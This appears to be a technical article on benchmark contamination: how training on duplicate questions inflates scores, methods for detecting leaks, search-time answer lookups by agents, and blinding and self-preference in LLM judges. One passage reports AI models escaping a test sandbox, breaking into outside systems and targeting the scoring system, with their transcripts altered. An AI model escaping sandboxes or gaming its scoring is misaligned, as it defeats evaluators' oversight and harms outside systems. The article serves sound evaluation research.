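On MuSR, the model improved as much on mysteries it had never seen in any form as on those whose duplicates it had trained on. It can't have memorised answers to the unseen mysteries, so it must have learned a method for this kind of puzzle. Comparing training solutions from two different models supports this explanation. The trained model reached about 86% with solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR, and about 82% with solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%. Some of the gain therefore came from the quality of the worked solutions, and duplicates with poor solutions might have helped less.

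The other benchmarks don't show the same pattern. Paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles made almost no difference, and a heavier rewrite that also shuffled the clues and changed the categories lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of these puzzles, so the comparison was already flawed. On MBPP, duplicates raised the score on the unseen half by 7.2 points, but each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gain could be chance.

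The comparison with similar non-duplicates is also not decisive. On MuSR, the non-duplicates hardly raised scores, while duplicates added about 20 points. But Olmo 3's training data contains little that resembles a MuSR mystery, and even the closest items had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. The result therefore applies to loosely related text, not to near misses such as murder mysteries with a different logical structure. On MBPP, where close neighbours do exist, the gap between duplicates and non-duplicates on the unseen half was 4.8 points, too small to be conclusive.

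Spiesberger and colleagues call the overall pattern shallow generalization, meaning that gains extend to other questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. MuSR fits this pattern best, although the evidence from its related benchmark, True Detective, is weak. Olmo 3 scores close to chance there, and scores on a test that is too hard can stay flat even if the model's reasoning has improved. MBPP doesn't fit, because training on its duplicates raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like a real improvement at writing short Python functions.

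### A dose based on real data

The training data in those experiments was all duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran another set with a proportion based on their search. They had estimated that, for each MBPP question, about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries, and kept the other 125 mysteries out of the training data. They trained three base models on this mixture and on a clean version, for ten passes each.

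| Model | Clean data, held-out half | With duplicates, held-out half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 |

Training on reworded duplicates of some questions raised scores by 10 to 11 points on the held-out half, which had no duplicates. Training on the same amount of exact copies raised held-out scores about as much for the two Qwen models but not at all for Olmo 3, although the difference between exact copies and reworded duplicates wasn't statistically significant for Olmo 3.

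The finding is important, and more convincing because it is consistent across three models, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Olmo 3 showed no gain by the fifth pass. Over the next five, the contaminated model rose by 5.9 points and the clean one fell by 6.4, so more than half the final gap came from the clean model getting worse. The Qwen results don't have this problem. All the significance tests compare scores question by question, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

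The dose of duplicates is also realistic for MBPP but not for MuSR, which has no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Long murder mysteries with worked solutions are much rarer than beginner programming exercises. Because all 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, one training example in 20 was a MuSR puzzle. The models also started near chance, scoring 50% to 56% on a test with two suspects per mystery, so they had a lot to gain from learning how such puzzles work. A stronger model that already solved most of them would have less to gain.

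Timing could also matter, because the duplicates came at the end of training, when the model had no chance to forget them. In *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?*, small models saw benchmark questions up to 144 times during pretraining, but the advantage disappeared when training continued on more than five times the data that a standard scaling rule recommends for the model's size. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports similar forgetting, although the effect of 144 repetitions remained statistically significant. The models in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* had up to 344 million parameters and saw exact copies of MATH questions during pretraining. Their gains came from memorisation and didn't generalise. These studies used much smaller models and exact copies, so they don't contradict the MuSR result, but they make it risky to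 assume that duplicates scattered through pretraining would have the same effect.

### When removing the matched questions isn't enough

Dropping the questions that have duplicates in the training data corrects the score if each duplicate helps only with the question it matches. If a duplicate also helps with other questions, scores on the remaining questions are inflated too.

Suppose a search of model B's training data finds duplicates of 60 of the 300 questions, and training on them raised B's overall pass rate from 64% to 72%, with about 72% on both the 60 matched questions and the other 240. Dropping the 60 therefore barely changes the score. An evaluator who compares the two groups also finds no difference and may conclude that the duplicates didn't inflate the score. If model A scored 66% without such help, it should rank above B, which would have scored 64% without the duplicates,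 but the evaluation ranks B first.

In the MuSR experiment, Olmo 3 scored 85.8% on the half with duplicates and 86.2% on the half without after training on new stories, compared with 66.0% before. Reports such as *IronLLM*, which found only small differences on most benchmarks after decontamination, are reassuring about memorised answers. But comparing scores with and without the matched questions can't detect a gain that reached all the questions, as it did here.

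A better remedy is to remove the duplicates from the training data, if the evaluator can still have the model retrained. Training a smaller model with and without the duplicates takes less compute and gives some idea of their effect, though the effect may be a different size in the larger model. If retraining is impossible, the evaluator can write new questions from different sources or drop every question of the affected type. Dropping only the matched questions may also make the test harder, because easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

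Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, where the model scores well above chance. If B beats A by six points on the 300 questions but not on the second benchmark, training on similar questions is a likely explanation. A lead on both probably reflects a broader skill, unless the second benchmark also has duplicates in the training data.

Some tests may have no questions without duplicates in the training data. Every MBPP question had a duplicate in a small sample of Olmo 3's training data, so the model's MBPP score measures how well it does exercises of a kind it has practised many times.

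## Checking a model whose training data cannot be searched

Few developers publish their training data, so an outside evaluator usually has to check the model's behaviour for signs that it was trained on the test questions. Some tests need only the model's answers. Others need log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each token of a text. Anyone can compute these for an open model, but many commercial services don't provide them.

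### Likelihood and membership tests

Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training text, so an unusually high probability for a test question may mean that the question was in its training data. A membership test scores each question on this basis. The simplest score is the average log-probability of the question's tokens. Other scores use only the most informative tokens, or adjust for how well a compression program shrinks the text, because repetitive text is easy for any model to predict.

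It is hard to tell text the model has seen from text that is merely easy to predict. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons why membership inference tests do badly on large models. A text that appears once in a huge corpus has little effect on the model, and unseen text often overlaps so much with the training data that the two are hard to separate.

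Some published membership tests seemed to work, but often because the "seen" and "unseen" texts they compared were different kinds of text. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined six datasets used to evaluate such tests. They trained a classifier on word counts alone, without querying any language model, and found strong differences between the seen and unseen texts in all six. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) explains how this happens. If all the unseen texts date from after the model's training, for example, guessing each text's date is enough to sort them.

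An evaluator who compares old public questions with newly written ones has the same problem. It's safer to draw 600 questions from one pool, pick 300 at random for the evaluation, and keep the rest private. If the first 300 leak, the other 300 are a fair comparison because the split was random.

Dataset inference makes this comparison for whole sets of texts, adding up weak signals from many of them. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested the method on parts of the Pile, a public training corpus, comparing them with held-out text from the same sources. The method was right in 28 of 32 cases. But it also wrongly indicated that three sizes of Olmo 2 had trained on the training splits of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, probably because the training and test splits differ in difficulty or style. Across three detection methods and 25 models, only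 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

Even a fair comparison can miss a leak if the set is small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of leaked questions that a test can detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions and $e$ is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation among unseen ones. With 300 questions and $e = 0.5$, the smallest detectable share of seen questions is 29%, or about 86 questions. That share rises to 41% if the evaluator has to estimate the unseen average from the 300 locked-away questions. The leak of 30 questions to model B would probably go unnoticed, and detecting it reliably would take about 2,500 questions.

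These figures are only a rough guide. The formula gave unreliable sample sizes in all nine setups that passed the researchers' validity checks, and simulating the planned test worked better. Still, "no evidence of contamination" means little unless the evaluator also reports how large a leak would have to be for the test to detect it.

### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that does not need a second set of questions. If the questions in a file are in random order, a model that has never seen the file should not give that order a higher probability than other orders, except by chance, but a model that has memorised the file may.

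1. Divide the file into blocks of consecutive questions.
2. Compute the log-probability of each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within the block many times and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract the average from the published order's log-probability, and test whether the mean difference across blocks is above zero.

To find how many copies of a test set the method needs to detect it, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a corpus containing ten test sets. For the seven sets that appeared at least 10 times, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the model hadn't seen the file) was below one in ten billion. For the three that appeared once, it was between 0.16 and 0.48, which is no evidence that the model had seen them. Detection became possible at around four copies.

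A positive result is strong evidence that the model trained on the file, provided the questions were in random order. Many benchmarks don't meet this condition. Numbered questions, or several questions in a row about the same passage, can lead any model to assign the published order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files had this problem. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the test to flag several multilingual benchmarks, including XQuAD, which has multiple questions about each passage. It's hard to interpret the *MEGAVERSE* results without knowing whether anyone had shuffled the files.

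The owner of a private set can shuffle it once and always store it in that order. Many kinds of leak could still produce a negative result, including a single copy, reworded questions, and questions that leaked one at a time. The smallest set in the experiment had 500 questions, so a file of 300 would probably need more copies in the training data to be detected.

### In-context examples

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called CoDeC. It measures the average log-probability of a question twice, first alone and then with another question from the same dataset in front of it. The score is the percentage of questions whose log-probability falls when the other question is added. The added question usually helps a model that is new to the dataset by showing the format and style. A model trained on the dataset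 has little to learn from the added question, which may also disrupt its recall.

A randomly chosen seen dataset had a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one 99.9% of the time. However, the unseen datasets all came out after the training data, so this comparison has the same weakness as the membership tests. A fine-tuning experiment is more convincing because it held the text constant. Training four models on each of ten datasets raised the score above 90% every time.

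Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning and scores below 60% as no evidence of contamination. They also recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. A high score for one model can be a false alarm. For example, GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because its chat training had damaged its ability to continue plain text.

A genuine high CoDeC score shows that the model trained on data of this kind, but not necessarily on these questions. A model fine-tuned on MMLU questions also got high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. In the Pile experiment by Zarzecki and colleagues, CoDeC flagged the unseen test text in all 16 cases, just as it flagged the training text. CoDeC is therefore useful for warning that a model trained on similar questions, but poor at detecting whether it trained on the test questions themselves.

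Low scores are less informative, especially for large models. Llama-Nemotron-Ultra, with 253 billion parameters, scored below 20% on every benchmark, while a related model with 4 billion parameters scored high on several. CoDeC also did not detect that the two larger Olmo 2 models had trained on GSM8K's training questions. A partial leak raises the score only slightly. If 30 of the 300 questions leaked, and all 30 lost probability along with 20% of the rest, the score would be 28%.

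### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that the makers of a benchmark put in its files. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks released in 2022, made the practice widely known. Developers can use the code to filter the files out of their training data, and evaluators can give a model the first few characters and see whether it completes the rest. If it does, it has almost certainly trained on a document that contained the code.

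Log-probabilities allow a more sensitive check, similar to the "exposure" statistic that Oren and colleagues discuss. The evaluator can generate 1,000 random codes, put one in the file of 300 questions and keep the other 999 secret. If the model gives the planted code a higher probability than all the others, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 1,000.

A model that can reproduce the canary code may have seen only a web page that quotes it, without any questions. Failure to reproduce the code is weak evidence that the questions stayed out of the training data, because people who copy a question into a forum rarely copy the code with it. A developer who filters out every document containing the code will also pass this test while keeping all the copies without it. Canaries are more useful for tracing leaks, because an evaluator who puts a different code in each contractor's copy of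 the file can tell which copy leaked.

### Newly written parallel questions

Another approach, which requires only the model's answers, is to write new questions to the same specification and compare the model's scores on the old and new sets. In the best-known example, GSM1k (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 school mathematics problems to match GSM8K. Some models scored up to about 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

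A lower score on new questions could mean that the old ones leaked or that the new ones are harder. Testing several models helps distinguish the two. If models A and B both lose five points, the new questions are probably harder, but if only B does, it is more likely that the old questions leaked into B's training data.

Equal scores on old and new questions don't rule out a leak. With 300 of each, a gap of less than about seven points could easily be chance, so the comparison would probably miss the four points that leaked questions added to B's score. If B had learned a method from the leaked questions, as Olmo 3 did with murder mysteries, its score on the new questions would be inflated too.

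Changing existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Benchmark Contamination* recommends choosing the changes (such as new names, new numbers or an added irrelevant clause) before scoring, then reporting the difference in scores with a confidence interval. A lower score on questions with new names suggests that the model relied on the familiar wording.

For bug-fixing tasks, *BenchChecker* (2026) tries to identify contaminated tasks from the model's text alone. Removing them lowered the ten leading submissions' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20% in relative terms. The drop shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025. This trend is encouraging if the detector is accurate, but the detector may also flag tasks where a model produced a fix close to the official one without having seen it.

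### How many copies it takes to raise a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, the latest version of the MATH pretraining study mentioned earlier, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of leaked copies affects scores on written answers. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH's 5,000 test questions and solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored close to those trained with none. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum.

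The memorisation behind these gains was so literal that no model got more than 0.04% right when the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers. The amount of test data in training was also very large. A hundred copies are about 140 million tokens, roughly 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest's.

Smaller amounts of test data in training did affect the log-probabilities. The researchers estimated the lowest loss (average negative log-probability per token) that models could reach on the test with unlimited training on data that excluded it. Almost every model trained on even one copy of the test had a lower loss than that. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the five small models it was based on. The result also doesn't show that an outside evaluator could detect a single copy, because the researchers could compare each model with a clean one of the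 same size and an outside evaluator can't.

Memorised answers break down as they get longer, because each token is another chance to go wrong. A model that reproduces each token with 99% probability will complete a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution about 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token $t$ of a solution roughly follows

$$\mathcal{L}_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

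where $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ depend on the model's size and the number of copies. When $E$ is clearly above zero, the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length. With heavy contamination, $E$ is close to zero and $\alpha$ can exceed 1, so the model becomes certain fast enough to recite even long solutions. Tests with one-word answers are therefore probably easier to memorise than tests with long ones.

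Random sampling also disrupts recitation. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models. It cut the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies of the test by a factor of up to 40. An evaluator could raise the temperature and look for a large drop in score, but the experiment doesn't show that this would work on a stronger model. The uncontaminated models in the experiment could solve hardly any MATH problems, whereas a capable model that had seen the answers could still keep most of its score by reasoning through many of the questions.

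### Leaks during and after the evaluation

Private questions can leak through the evaluation itself. The companies that run models A and B receive all 300 questions, and the company that runs the judge receives the reference answers too. If B's developer also provides the judge, it has the complete answer key on its servers. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) reviewed 255 papers and estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark items to OpenAI's models in roughly a year. OpenAI may not have trained on those items, but outsiders couldn't check.

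The best way to keep test questions out of training data is to run an open judge model on the evaluator's own machines. Otherwise, the evaluator needs an account whose terms rule out training on the prompts, and a record of every service that received the questions. Questions printed in a paper can also end up in later training data, so examples for papers should come from outside the scored set.

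A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test, which *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) calls search-time contamination. The paper reports that on three benchmarks, agents found the dataset with its answers on the hosting site Hugging Face for about 3% of questions, and that accuracy on these questions fell after the researchers blocked the site.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaks on six medical benchmarks. They used a model to check whether the pages visited by one agent, Tongyi Deep Research, revealed the answer.

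| Benchmark | Questions with answer found | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

When the agent found the answer to a MedMCQA question, it was right about 98% of the time. If it would otherwise have got 72.5% of those questions right, finding the answers accounts for about 6 of the 15 points it gained from searching. On MedXpertQA, searching added 12 points although the agent found hardly any answers, so most of that gain probably came from legitimate research.

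Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, based on Humanity's Last Exam, but the evidence for this figure is weak. They compared the agent's overall score with its score on questions where the search returned no benchmark-related links. On MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions without such links than it did overall. Questions with and without these links probably differ in difficulty.

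How often these leaks occur also depends on the agent. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, compared with 2.7% for Tongyi. *Benchmark Contamination* recommends reporting this kind of leak for each run because a benchmark's makers can't rule it out in advance. Evaluators who allow web access should save the search logs and check them for pages that contain the questions.

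Answers can remain in the test environment after the internet is cut off, for example in a code repository whose history includes the fix. A capable model may also get around the restriction. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the sandbox of a cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems. OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that they were targeting the scoring system. The models' transcripts had also been altered, so an evaluator needs a record of network traffic separate from the transcripts.

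### Private, rotating and dated questions

Keeping questions private prevents them from being copied into training data, but *Benchmark Contamination* lists four other ways a score can be inflated. The model may have trained on the documents behind the questions, on later reports of an outcome it is supposed to predict, or on many questions of the same pattern. It may also find answers during the test. For example, if private medical questions are based on published case reports, the model may have trained on those reports before the questions were written.

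An audit in the same paper covered 20 evaluation papers and 21 documents released by seven organizations, and none addressed all five of these routes. The two coders often disagreed about which items applied, so the audit's more detailed percentages are less reliable.

Outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes or repeat the evaluation. Questions written after a model's training cutoff can be public, because the model can't have trained on them, although it may have trained on similar older ones. To compare two models, the evaluator can use only questions written after both cutoffs, which may leave few. The cutoffs must also cover fine-tuning data, which is often more recent than the pretraining data.

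Rotating the test questions replaces old ones before they have much time to leak. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that regularly refreshed questions prevent contamination rather than detect it, and that they need continuous maintenance. They also make scores from different dates hard to compare. If model A answered the spring questions and model B the autumn ones, B's six-point lead might only mean that the autumn questions were easier.

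The simplest fix is to test A again on the autumn questions, but its developer may have withdrawn it by then. The evaluator can prepare for this by carrying over 100 of the 300 questions from one set to the next and comparing the models on those. The confidence interval would be about 1.7 times as wide as with all 300, and the shared questions would have had six more months to leak into training data.

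## Hiding who wrote each answer from the judge

Models A and B each answer the 300 questions, which gives the judge 600 answers to mark. The judge should not be able to tell which model wrote each one, because judges mark identical text differently when the name attached to it changes. Removing the names is easy and prevents this error, but it does much less to reduce self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of related models, more than their quality warrants.

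### The blinding procedure

1. Fix the rubric, the judge's prompt and version, and the grounds for excluding an answer before anyone sees a mark.
2. Give each answer a random code. Keep the list that links codes to models in a separate file that nobody involved in the marking can open.
3. Copy only the text of the answer into a new record. File names, folder paths, author fields, timestamps, token counts and model settings stay behind.
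4. Search the answers for self-descriptions, such as "as a model trained by" and a company's name, and replace them with a neutral phrase. Apply the same rule to both models and log every change. Leave names that belong to the answer, since an answer about Claude Monet needs the painter's first name.
5. Shuffle the 600 answers and send each one to the judge in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers can't help it recognise a model's habits.
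6. When comparing answers in pairs, call them "Response 1" and "Response 2" and draw the order at random for each question. (The order can itself sway the judge, which needs a separate test.)
7. Save the finished marks in a form that nobody can alter, and only then open the list of codes.

Deciding which results to exclude after seeing the scores can undo the benefits of blinding. Suppose B returned five empty answers. If they count as failures, B's score stays at 72%. If the evaluator sees that score and then discards the five as technical faults, the score rises to 73.2%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how judges treat their own model families, guarded against this by setting its exclusion rules before calculating any preference. Those rules excluded a judge that called 88.5% of comparisons ties and one of the three human graders, who agreed poorly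 with the other two.

Human graders must be blind too, and so must whoever settles disputed marks. That person should see the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the model's name or which mark came from the AI judge. A tie-breaker who knows which model is the new product could favour it in every close case without meaning to. A script, or someone who does no marking, should remove the models' self-descriptions, because whoever removes them will see them. After marking, the evaluator can ask the graders to guess which model wrote each of a sample of answers. If they are right well over half the time, the blinding has failed.

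Outsiders have to trust the evaluator's claim that the judge scored the answers before learning which model wrote them. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes that the judge publish a hash of each score, combined with a secret random string, before learning the model's name. Anyone can later check that the score matches the hash. Their version runs on a blockchain, but publishing a single hash of the whole score file, combined with a secret string, would serve much the same purpose. Either method shows only that nobody changed the scores afterwards, not that the judge hadn't seen the names some other way.

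### What labels do to the marks

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a short blog post for ten titles. The same three models then judged all 30 posts with no names, with true names and with two sets of swapped names. The name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. Claude gave its own posts 60% of its votes for best post when the names were true, but only 18% when its posts were labelled "Gemini".

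Names shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points, but ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness by no more than 12. The votes come from only ten titles and three judges, and some of the paper's figures contradict each other, so the exact sizes are unreliable. Names could still plausibly affect votes more than ratings, because a judge that has to pick a winner between similar posts has little else to base its choice on.

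These shifts reflect both what a judge associates with a name and whether the name is its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the two effects by using only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". Their judges rated sets of 20 story elements that ten models had picked from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each judge saw pairs made up of its own set and another model's, which it had earlier scored about equally, and rated each set under both labels.

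The same set scored 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale when it was labeled as the judge's own. Who had actually picked it made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and six of them both raised scores under that label and lowered them under the other. The team repeated the test with 90 research proposals, and the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1.

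Even a file name can change a judge's score. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three current judges to score the writing in four unpublished, human-written documents from 0 to 10. Only the file name varied, for example "Document_from_Claude" or "Document_from_Sergey", and each judge scored every version 152 times. The average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points. AI model names in the file name lowered the scores given by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon but raised those given by Claude Sonnet 5.5.

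The differences reached 0.85 points on single documents. Sonnet scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own family's name than under its rivals' names, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. The shift depends on the document, so an evaluator can't measure it once and subtract it from every score. Popov sent the file names as text in the prompt, and a small check with real uploads gave different shifts, so the sizes may differ in other set-ups.

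All three studies asked for opinions about quality, and labels may matter less when an answer is either right or wrong. Pardasani and Singh tested 18 combinations of judge and author on up to 29 factual questions each. Showing the author's name changed the scores significantly in only one combination, about what chance would produce. Their pilot is too small to rule out an effect, and even a small one could matter. If seeing the label led the judge to change six of B's 300 marks from fail to pass, that would account for two points of B's six-point lead.

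### Why hiding the names isn't enough

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. All eight then ranked the answers, which were shown without names and in random order. To measure self-preference, the team compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the average ranking that answer received from the other seven judges. If a judge ranks its own answer second and the others rank it fourth on average, the bias is two places.

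Every judge favoured its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The team repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the names shown, and the average bias was 1.15 places, compared with 1.24 when the names were hidden. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce self-preference in this test. Removing the rubric made no clear difference either.

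This doesn't necessarily conflict with the strong effect of the phrase "your own selection", because a model's name is a different cue. A judge may be unable to identify its own version, so GPT-5.6 Sol may not recognize an answer labeled "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own.

Chae and colleagues also ran a blind test, in which self-preference disappeared on average. They adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. With all ten judges, sets scored 0.18 points higher when the judge had picked them itself. But two judges gave nearly everything the same one or two scores, and without them the difference was 0.003 points. An analysis that kept all ten but let the effect differ from judge to judge also found no significant average effect. The judges varied widely, though, so some may still have preferred their own selections.

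The results probably differ because of what the judges could still see once the names were removed. In the medical study, each answer kept its author's wording, layout, choice of evidence and reasoning. In the story task, every model chose from the same ready-made sentences, so its selection contained none of its own writing. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing, but those patterns didn't lead the judges to favour their own selections. The two studies also differ in subject, scoring method and statistical controls, so the comparison alone can't prove that writing style is the cause.

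Awuni and colleagues found some more direct evidence by measuring how predictable each answer was to the judge. Judges typically gave each token of a same-family answer a probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for answers from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated same-family effect by 61%. This is only a correlation. Judges may rate text higher because it is predictable, or shared standards for what a good answer contains may make the text both more predictable and more highly rated.

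### Disguising the style

If judges respond to style, changing the style should weaken self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using reading-comprehension questions with known answers. Each answer was a choice with a short explanation, and the judge compared its own answer with another model's. The critical cases are those where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

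Replacing two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms made judges worse at recognizing their own work and more accurate in these cases. For example, Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 33.5% and Kimi K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%, but both still chose their own wrong answer about two times in three. Human annotators who compared the original and altered explanations found no difference in quality.

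Mahbub and Feng tried a fuller disguise, in which the judge rewrote the other model's answer in its own words so that both explanations had the judge's style. Judges then became better at recognising their own answers and favoured their own wrong answers more. The researchers attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with when there was no difference in style. Rewording can't remove that cue without changing what the answer says. The rewriting may also have weakened some correct explanations, since the model that rewrote them had got the question wrong.

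Another experiment separated style from agreement by pairing the other model's correct choice with an explanation written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice, even though they had chosen differently themselves. Both cues affect the verdict, and style can outweigh agreement.

Rewriting answers before scoring them is risky because the rewriting model can fix or introduce mistakes. Even the two-word changes lowered DeepSeek-V3's overall accuracy by 2.8 points, because it also favored its own correct answers less often. Rewriting is more useful as a check, where the evaluator can reword 50 answers from each model, have the judge mark both versions, and see whether one model's marks change more than the other's.

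### Telling self-preference from good judgment

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a rival's in 99.4% of comparisons, but its answers also came first 69% of the time across all eight judges. According to Mahbub and Feng, DeepSeek-V3 as a judge picked itself over other models 73% of the time when its true win rate was 66%, so only the seven-point difference could be bias.

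Awuni and colleagues show how badly the obvious measurement can mislead. Four model families judged each other's answers in pairs, and each cell of the results gives the support that judge family $j$ gave to answers from family $c$. They describe it as

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ is the judge's general tendency, $b_c$ is the quality of the family's answers, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is whatever is special to the pairing. Self-preference belongs in $\gamma$. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families mixes $\gamma$ with $b$, so good models look biased. The remedy is to keep the answers fixed and compare judges.

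| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Same-family lift | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |

The obvious measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi neutral because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, but the lift is the same for both. Adjusting for the verdicts of blinded human graders didn't shrink the same-family effect, which is good evidence that it isn't just a reward for quality. But the graders agreed on only two thirds of the items, so they may have missed some differences in quality.

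Even when the judge's own answer is known to be wrong, voting for it needn't be favouritism. A model that got a question wrong probably also finds the answers hard to judge, and may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test for this by swapping answers. They record the probability $s$ that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over a better one. Then they replace its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and record the probability again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

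$$\Delta s = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

In reproductions of four earlier studies, this baseline removed 89.6% of the measured effect on average, and only about half the findings stayed statistically significant. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 32.9% of the time, but it voted for another model's wrong answers 4.7 percentage points more often. Roytburg and colleagues also re-tested three judges on the reading questions that Mahbub and Feng had used, and two showed no self-preference.

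The baseline is an improvement, but the 89.6% figure exaggerates how much of the bias it accounts for. The calculation starts from the raw rate of votes for wrong answers, which would be 50% even for a judge that guessed at random. The average also includes cases where the effect reversed, which count as reductions of more than 100%. Several larger judges kept a substantial bias. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B was 23 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's, and Qwen2.5 72B was 19 points more likely. These are old models, and since the larger ones tended to show more self-preference, the result isn't very reassuring about current judges.

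A judge can also skew the scores without preferring its own answers. Suppose the judge is model A, and A and B each get 100 of the 300 questions wrong. The judge passes half of the wrong answers to questions it can't solve and a tenth of the wrong answers to questions it can, no matter which model wrote them. All of A's wrong answers are to questions the judge can't solve, so 50 of them pass. If 60 of B's wrong answers are to questions the judge can't solve and 40 are to questions it can, only 34 pass. A then scores 5.3 percentage points higher than B, when their scores should be equal. Roytburg's baseline would correctly show no self-preference here, but it wouldn't remove this error. A reference answer should reduce it, because the judge no longer has to solve the question.

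Comparing answers of equal quality is another way to isolate self-preference. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of ten. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer regardless of which answer came first, and subtracted how often it did the same for a given answer when other models had written both. Of 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, by 31 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most, by 23.

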